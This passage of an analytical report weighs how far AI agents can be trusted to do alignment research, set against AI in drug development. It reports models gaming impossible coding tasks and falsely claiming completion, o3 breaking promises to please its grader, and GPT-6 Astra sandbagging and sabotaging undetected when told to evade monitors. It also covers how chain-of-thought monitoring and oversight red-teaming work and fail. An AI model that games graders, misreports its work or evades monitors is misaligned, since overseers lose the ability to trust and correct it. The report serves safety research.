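- Copies of one model share the same weights, data and training, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of separate human teams.
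- Agents produce far more research. A larger body of evidence can hide more links between studies, and reviewers under pressure check each study less carefully.
- A method for aligning superintelligent AI may depend on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow at all.

Anthropic's April study is consistent with some of these reasons. Its agents found shortcuts that no researcher had predicted, and when left to themselves, they soon settled on similar ideas. But the researchers caught many of the shortcuts.

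The paper also cites high rates of misbehaviour on impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. These figures show that models make serious errors, but they count only the errors people found, so they don't measure how many people miss. A better test would take alignment papers written by human and AI researchers, plant or identify errors in each, and count how many get past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues propose part of this test, in which one team tells an agent to hide errors in a set of papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

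AI reviewers may also catch mistakes that people miss. In the theoretical physics test, specialists found errors in their own solutions only after GPT-6 Astra disagreed with them. That worked because the specialists could recheck their calculations, which is much easier than rechecking a judgement about what an experiment implies.

People may also learn to discount research by AI. A company that gave a thousand AI papers only as much weight as ten human ones would be less likely to fool itself, but it would gain much less from automation than one would expect from the number of papers.

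### Models that favour their grader

Some experimental evidence now supports the first reason, that training selects for whatever judges approve. During reinforcement learning, a model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as a model that does whatever the automated grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

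The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The team used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and act accordingly.

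Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
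|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions increasingly followed the style the grader favored when users or OpenAI's leaders preferred a different one. When the documents instead described a conflict between users' and leaders' preferences, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to the documents in general.

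The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary honesty test might have found only that figure and missed the 87%. If an agent with the same tendency did alignment research, it might produce whatever it believed reviewers would reward, although Højmark and colleagues did not test this.

The evidence of an increase during training comes from one run of an old model, mostly on short programming tasks. Released models have had safety training, which may change the result. But safety training also uses graders, and a model that already follows its grader could learn what the safety grader rewards without becoming honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such training will generalise less well as models become better at working out what is being rewarded.

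### Reading a model's reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought is one way to find out why it behaves well. In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 sometimes wrote openly there about what the grader would want before it broke its promise. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers, including Pachocki, from several AI companies and other organisations, recommended more work on such monitoring but acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour.

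OpenAI's approach is to reward the result of the reasoning and leave the reasoning itself alone, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything in it. Pachocki writes that the company concealed the chains of thought of its first reasoning model from users mainly to protect them from pressure to look acceptable. He gives three reasons why the method is becoming less reliable:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the reasoning no longer stays separate from what training rewards.
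- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning at all.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports such a decline. Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign of a secret code in the reasoning. These results come largely from tests in which people asked the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of its abilities than of its inclinations.

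By OpenAI's other measures, Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the flagging system relied partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of that drop could be due to misbehaviour that the system no longer detects. This is a practical example of the problem of the five tests, since a decline in monitoring could make several safety results look better at once.

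Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with signals from inside the network. Some evidence suggests this would help. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Researchers still have to work out what such a signal means and whether the model would act on it.

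### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* contains some of the best replies to the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, though it was written a year earlier. One builds on his point that people can judge research by the process behind it as well as by its content. A detective who hears a long, consistent alibi believes it partly because of the details and partly because the suspect is unlikely to be able to invent so many. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager whose checks catch only honest mistakes in an employee's code can still rely on those checks if the manager has good evidence that the employee is not hiding anything.

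An AI agent's track record can provide evidence about whether to trust its findings, so reviewers need not catch every error by inspecting its papers. If agents trained on the easiest problems also do well on somewhat harder ones, that is evidence about how they will do on problems too hard for people to check.

The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on evidence about how the AI produced its findings, and that evidence may be getting worse. If a model fits its behaviour to what a grader is likely to reward, its record on problems people can check may not predict its behaviour on problems they can't check. And if it writes down less of its reasoning, reviewers lose one of their best ways to see how it reached a result. Carlsmith himself notes that people usually have better evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research than that an AI is.

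He also gives examples of the experiments on evaluation that agents could run in large numbers:

- One AI argues for a true answer and another for a false one, to see whether a judge who does not know the subject picks the right side.
- Developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialities then try to reproduce them with the model's help.
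- Researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help allows people to find them.
- An AI that knows nothing after a certain date forecasts later events, which people can compare with what happened.

Each experiment has an answer that somebody knows, so people can score the results. Such experiments are a strong reply to the claim that researchers are helpless when tasks are hard to supervise, because they turn part of the problem into the kind of empirical work agents already do well. It is still unclear whether a method that helps people judge string theory would also help them judge whether a model is scheming.

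Human alignment research has the same weakness, because experts disagree about which work is good, share biases, and rely on the same proxies. Refusing AI help would not produce a trustworthy safety assessment either, and Carlsmith worries that people working without AI would be far too slow if AI were speeding up capabilities research. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains such errors. The disagreement is over how much worse AI would make them, which nobody in the debate has measured.

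Anthropic has a narrower reply. It chose known failures for its August study partly because an objective benchmark can show whether a method works, and it considers such research comparatively safe to automate. This argument is reasonable but limited. A benchmark can show that a method reduces deception on a set of questions, whether a person or an AI invented the method, but people still have to decide what the result implies for a more capable model.

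### Generalisation and scalable oversight

Agents trained on human approval would reproduce human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues therefore consider two other ways to make agents reliable at tasks that are hard to supervise, generalisation and scalable oversight, but neither is ready.

Generalisation means training an agent on an easier task and relying on the skill to carry over to a harder one. For example, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns enough about models to design a test that exposes a dishonest model. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad tests. Developers also cannot simply check whether the skill carried over, because they would have to judge the agent's work on the harder task. They need either a theory that predicts how training carries over or a better way to evaluate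 the result. Pachocki thinks such a theory is unlikely soon, at least without the help of more powerful AI.

Scalable oversight tries to provide the better evaluation, often by dividing a judgement into smaller ones. In a debate, two AI systems might argue about a safety assessment until they reach one disputed step, which a person then decides. This works only if the steps are easier to judge than the whole. The disputed step might be how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a far more capable one, and experts could disagree about that. Carlsmith similarly finds it hard to see how a large team of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely the task was divided.

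Combining the answers is also difficult. Debate was designed for claims that follow logically from their parts. A safety assessment consists of probabilities that may depend on one another, as with the five tests, and existing methods have no good way to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its main lessons, so that people have less to check and fewer links between results to miss. Another agent could test the summary by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. Researchers could also test oversight methods now on problems that only experts can judge.

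The argument about undetected errors applies even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. An AI trying to undermine alignment research could also plant errors designed to pass review, hold back good ideas, or behave well only where it expected people to check. Guarding against this would require much stronger checks.

### What a clinical trial can settle

Medicine has a better defence against persuasive mistakes because it tests drugs in clinical trials. If rentosertib does not slow the loss of lung function in its Phase 3 trial, it will not matter how convincing PandaOmics' case for the target was or whether anyone could follow it. All the drug's laboratory evidence may rest on one wrong idea about the disease, but the trial's result does not depend on that idea. About seven in ten drugs that reach Phase 2 fail there, which suggests how often good laboratory evidence misleads people.

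*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, explains the difference as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a drug to patients is a direct test but may kill them, and the safe alternative, testing it in a dish, may give results that don't hold for patients. Medicine has many steps in between, so a few volunteers can take a limited risk. Capabilities research does too, since a developer can test an AI trader with pretend money and then with a little real money. The note suggests there may be no test of a superintelligent model that is both reasonably direct and reasonably safe.

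Medicine relies on proxies more than this contrast implies. Many trials measure a surrogate endpoint, such as the tumour shrinkage behind sotorasib's approval, in place of the outcome patients care about. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. A controlled trial then found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on placebo. Doctors had relied on the surrogate for years, but researchers could discover the mistake by counting deaths. Alignment researchers cannot make the equivalent check on a model whose failure could be catastrophic.

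Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000. Even if 3,000 people took it in a Phase 3 trial, the chance of seeing a single case would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%

Doctors usually discover such harms after a drug is approved, so medicine also relies on safety judgments that later turn out to be wrong. But the drug usually harms one patient at a time, and a regulator can withdraw it.

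AI is easier to test than drugs in one respect, because a developer can run far more test conversations than a drug company can recruit patients. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, 300,000 test conversations have about a 95% chance of including at least one case. But this helps only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use and somebody recognises the dangerous behaviour. Unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. The late version of o3 acted very differently depending on what it predicted its grader would reward.

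Developers can still learn from the failures of current models, as OpenAI did when it added restrictions after agents compromised its infrastructure in July. Medicine handles harmful drugs in much the same way, and the approach works while failures remain small enough to survive. How long it will keep working depends largely on how gradually models improve. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures give some warning about the next one. After a large jump in capability, evidence from weaker models would be much less useful, and the developer would have to decide whether to release the new model without having seen a comparable one fail.

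## Measures and thresholds proposed for judging AI's contribution

A company deciding whether to release a model or a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug can judge the evidence more fairly if it has decided beforehand what would be enough. Researchers, companies and regulators have proposed many measures of AI's part in research. Most show how much work AI does or whether people can trust the result, and only a few would show what a field gained from using it.

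### Measures of automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), proposes fourteen measures for AI companies. They are five kinds of experiment, two staff surveys, three records of daily work and four statistics about each company, such as how it divides its computing power.

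OpenAI already publishes some of these figures, such as how often its agents succeed at research tasks. The less familiar measures concern oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the research process and having informed control over it. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Agents can widen this gap by writing more code than people can review, but they can also narrow it by leaving detailed logs and freeing up researchers to read them.

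To track the gap, a company would take random samples of its agents' code and analyses. It would record who reviewed each sample, what defects were found, and whether anyone noticed them before the company used the work. It would also count the times an agent tried to sabotage an experiment or hide misbehaviour. These results are hard to interpret, because a fall in recorded defects could mean that agents had improved or that reviewers were missing more.

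Planted errors can help tell these apart. In oversight red-teaming, as Chan and colleagues call it, a company instructs an AI system to subvert a copy of the company's research process and measures how often its monitoring catches the attempt. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and also find 30 genuine ones, there were probably about 30/0.6 = 50 genuine errors, of which they missed 20. This estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If training removes mainly the errors that people notice, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the remaining genuine errors would be harder to catch and their true number would be higher than estimated.

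### Whether safety work keeps pace

Many AI safety experts fear recursive self-improvement because alignment may not advance as fast as other capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Chan and colleagues recommend two easy ways to check whether alignment is keeping pace. A company can compare its agents' scores on safety tasks with their scores on capabilities tasks, and it can ask staff in both areas how much faster AI makes them. Randomised comparisons in each field would take much more effort. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so researchers would first have to write more tests for safety work such as interpretability and red teaming.

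Speed-ups alone could wrongly suggest that safety is gaining on capabilities. If agents triple what each safety researcher produces and double what each capabilities researcher produces, but the company also moves half its safety staff to other work, safety output grows only 1.5 times while capabilities output doubles. A useful report would therefore include staff numbers and computing power for each side. Companies may consider these figures commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some measures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals.

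In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It plans to keep publishing figures even without a requirement, as far as security and trade secrets allow. A legal requirement would make it harder for a company to stop reporting when its figures looked bad. But a law modelled on OpenAI's report would produce plenty of data on activity and almost none on whether safety is keeping pace, because that report leaves out the share of agents' work that goes to safety.

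These measures also lack agreed thresholds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody knows what value of any of them would indicate too much risk. The paper also objects that oversight red-teaming, as Chan and colleagues describe it, mostly tests automated monitors rather than whether the people in charge understand the research. It notes that recent proposals for pacing AI development include capability checkpoints and caps on computing power for capabilities research. A cap is a definite number, but it limits an input to research instead of measuring the results.

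Anthropic came closer to a threshold for automation when it asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. The question is clear, but the answers are impressions, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. A relative threshold would avoid the need to define a dangerous level of automation. For example, a company could commit to slowing capabilities research whenever it was growing faster than safety research. Outsiders could hold the company to that only if it published both growth rates.

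### The FDA's framework for AI evidence

Drug regulators have gone further in deciding when to trust what an AI model produces. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its main idea is credibility, meaning evidence-based trust in a model's performance for one particular use.

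The framework has seven steps. The company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and on how serious a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two invented examples:

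- A drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so patients in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after each dose. The company now wants a model to pick out low-risk patients who can go home. Nothing else informs the choice, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high.
- A manufacturer wants a model to check from images that every vial contains the right amount of a drug. A wrong amount would be serious, but staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch. The model therefore has less influence, and the risk is medium.

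The FDA may ask for full details of a model's data, design and testing if the model is high-risk, and for very little if it is low-risk.

By the same reasoning, automated safety research is difficult to approve. If an agent's assessment alone decided whether a company released a highly capable model, the agent's influence and the harm from a mistake would both be as great as possible. The vial manufacturer lowers its risk by measuring some vials directly, but alignment researchers cannot make a comparable direct measurement.

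The FDA's guidance is still a draft. Henderson notes in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that the agency had not completed it more than a year after comments closed in April 2025, and the FDA drug centre's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* also describes it as a draft. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left, which makes the pace of further work uncertain. In November, however, the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority.

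In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued ten non-binding joint principles. According to the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), developers should give a model a clear role, match the amount of testing to the risk, test people and AI working together, and re-evaluate the model as the data change.

### Uses of AI that the guidance leaves out

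The FDA's draft does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes AI that only makes a company more efficient, such as by drafting an application, as long as this does not affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study. The joint principles list laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval, but not discovery. Henderson says that a separate European framework includes discovery and that the two agencies are converging.

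The FDA's framework would not apply to the choice of rentosertib's target or the design of its molecule, the steps for which Insilico credits AI. This makes sense for a regulator, because patients need to know whether a drug works, not who thought of it. As a result, approval doesn't show whether AI was necessary. Henderson reports that the FDA counted more than 500 applications with AI components between 2016 and 2023, but this measures activity, and a minor use of AI may count as much as an important one.

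*CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's drug centre plans guidance on checking AI software used in manufacturing and clinical studies. In September, the FDA also issued a rule that replaces many references to animal studies with the broader term "nonclinical", which includes computer modelling. *Beyond Animal Testing* (National Law Review, 2026) says the rule will take effect on 4 February 2027 unless the FDA receives significant objections. The rule adds no testing requirements, and the FDA will still judge each method by the decision it supports. If good models replace some animal studies, the gain should show up as a shorter time between choosing a molecule and starting Phase 1.

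The FDA has also proposed a pilot programme on using AI to improve early-phase trials. Companies and academics have asked it to set specific metrics and goals, according to *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. They have a good case, because if the FDA chose its measures after the pilot, it could probably find one that had improved.

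### Predictions made before the result

Since 1994, structural biologists have tested protein prediction methods through a competition called CASP, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have not yet published. AlphaFold 2's success in the 2020 round was convincing because nobody could have looked up the answers or picked out the best examples afterwards.

Researchers can do the same with clinical trials. Alex Aliper and colleagues at Insilico posted predictions for several Phase 2 trials before the results were known, and in 2023 they reported that 79% of those with results had been correct. At the average Phase 2 success rate given earlier, someone who always predicted failure would be right about 72% of the time.

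It is better to register a probability for each drug and use the Brier score. A forecaster who gives every drug a 28% chance, the average rate, can expect a score of 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.20. If a model could correctly divide the drugs into one half with a 46% chance and another with a 10% chance, its expected score would be

0.5 × (0.46 × 0.54) + 0.5 × (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.17

The lower score would show that the model can predict to some extent which drugs work. The drugs don't have to come from AI, so a team could register a reasoning model's predictions for trials that are already running and score most of them within two years. The main danger is that early results have leaked into the model's training data.

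A side-by-side comparison would test whether AI chooses targets better than people do. An AI system and a group of experts would each name ten targets for the same disease, and a laboratory would test all twenty without knowing who had chosen which. If eight of the AI's targets and three of the experts' worked, chance alone would give the AI a lead at least that large only about 3% of the time. Peltz's liver project made this kind of comparison, but it tested only five targets, too few for a firm conclusion. Even a clear lead in cell tests would not show that the targets matter in patients.

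### Planted flaws and blinded teams

Alignment researchers can create a test with a known answer by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who do not know what it is to find it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The unsuccessful team could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

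Adding models without a flaw would make the test harder to pass by luck or by calling every model flawed. If a team receives ten models and knows that five are flawed, it has one chance in 252 of guessing exactly those five. Giving AI agents to a randomly chosen half of the teams would then measure how much the agents add to what teams achieve without them, which AuditBench could not do because its agents worked alone. The weakness of any such test, including AuditBench, is that natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

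### Held-out failures, repetition and transfer

Anthropic's August study hid one benchmark for each type of failure. A stricter test would hide a whole type of failure. Agents might work on nine kinds of misbehaviour, and researchers would then check whether the agents' methods also reduced a tenth kind that the agents had not been told about. Success would suggest that the methods had improved the model's behaviour more generally, beyond its answers to familiar tests.

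Outsiders have already strengthened findings by human researchers by repeating their work. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers at OpenAI then found the same effect in other models and with other kinds of training. To repeat work by AI agents, outsiders would need the code, the trained models and a list of failed attempts. They should also use a different company's agents, to avoid repeating the same mistakes.

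Transfer to a deployed model is harder to show. Neither of Anthropic's experiments on its own models showed a benefit in public use. A company could test for one by randomly assigning users to a model trained with the agents' method or to the same model trained without it. If ordinary deception occurred in one conversation in 1,000 and the method halved that rate, the test would need about 47,000 conversations in each group, by the formula used earlier for drug trials. A popular chatbot could supply these quickly. Such a test would be alignment's closest equivalent to a Phase 3 trial, but it would suit only failures that are mild enough to risk and that monitors can recognise.

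### Safety cases open to outside review

Highly capable models could do too much harm for such a trial, so developers would have to rely on an argument instead. Bowkis and colleagues treat a safety case as one form of overall assessment. A risk report or even one person's judgement could serve the same purpose less formally.

An early example is the pilot report Anthropic published in 2025 on the risk that its models would carry out sabotage. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. Outside review is meant to find such problems, because a correct conclusion based on weak reasoning may not hold for the next model. To also show what AI contributed, a safety case would have to state which studies agents had done and how people had checked them.

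If the new model will itself do alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues also require the assessment to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next model. A standard that seems strict for one release may be too lenient when each model helps to approve the next, because the risk of error accumulates. If each assessment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

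The table compares the measures. The times are rough estimates that assume work begins now, except for rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, which is already under way.

| Field | Measure | Level of gain | How it could mislead | How soon it could report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Agents' running time, code and experiments | Activity | Can grow without faster progress | Already does |
| AI research | Speed-up, staff and computing power for safety and capabilities | Mostly activity | Staff misjudge their own speed | Months |
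| AI research | Defects in agents' work, adjusted using planted errors | Reliability of results | Genuine errors may be harder to catch | Months |
| Medicine | FDA credibility assessment | Reliability of results | Leaves out discovery | With each application |
| Medicine | Registered predictions of trial results | New result | Predicting failure is usually right; results may leak | One to two years |
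| Medicine | AI's targets against experts' targets | New result | Success in cells may not carry over to patients | One to two years for cells; 2030s for patients |
| Medicine | Phase 3 trial | Close to an outcome | Tests the drug, not the need for AI | Late 2029 for rentosertib |
| Alignment | Planted flaws and blinded teams | New result | Natural flaws may be harder to find | Weeks to months |
| Alignment | Held-out failures | New result | The hidden failure may resemble the known ones | Weeks to months |
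| Alignment | Repetition by outsiders | New result | Outsiders may share the same assumptions | Months |
| Alignment | Randomised test in a deployed model | Outcome | Covers only mild failures that monitors recognise | Months |
| Alignment | Safety case with outside review | Predicted outcome | Its studies may share a blind spot | With each major release |
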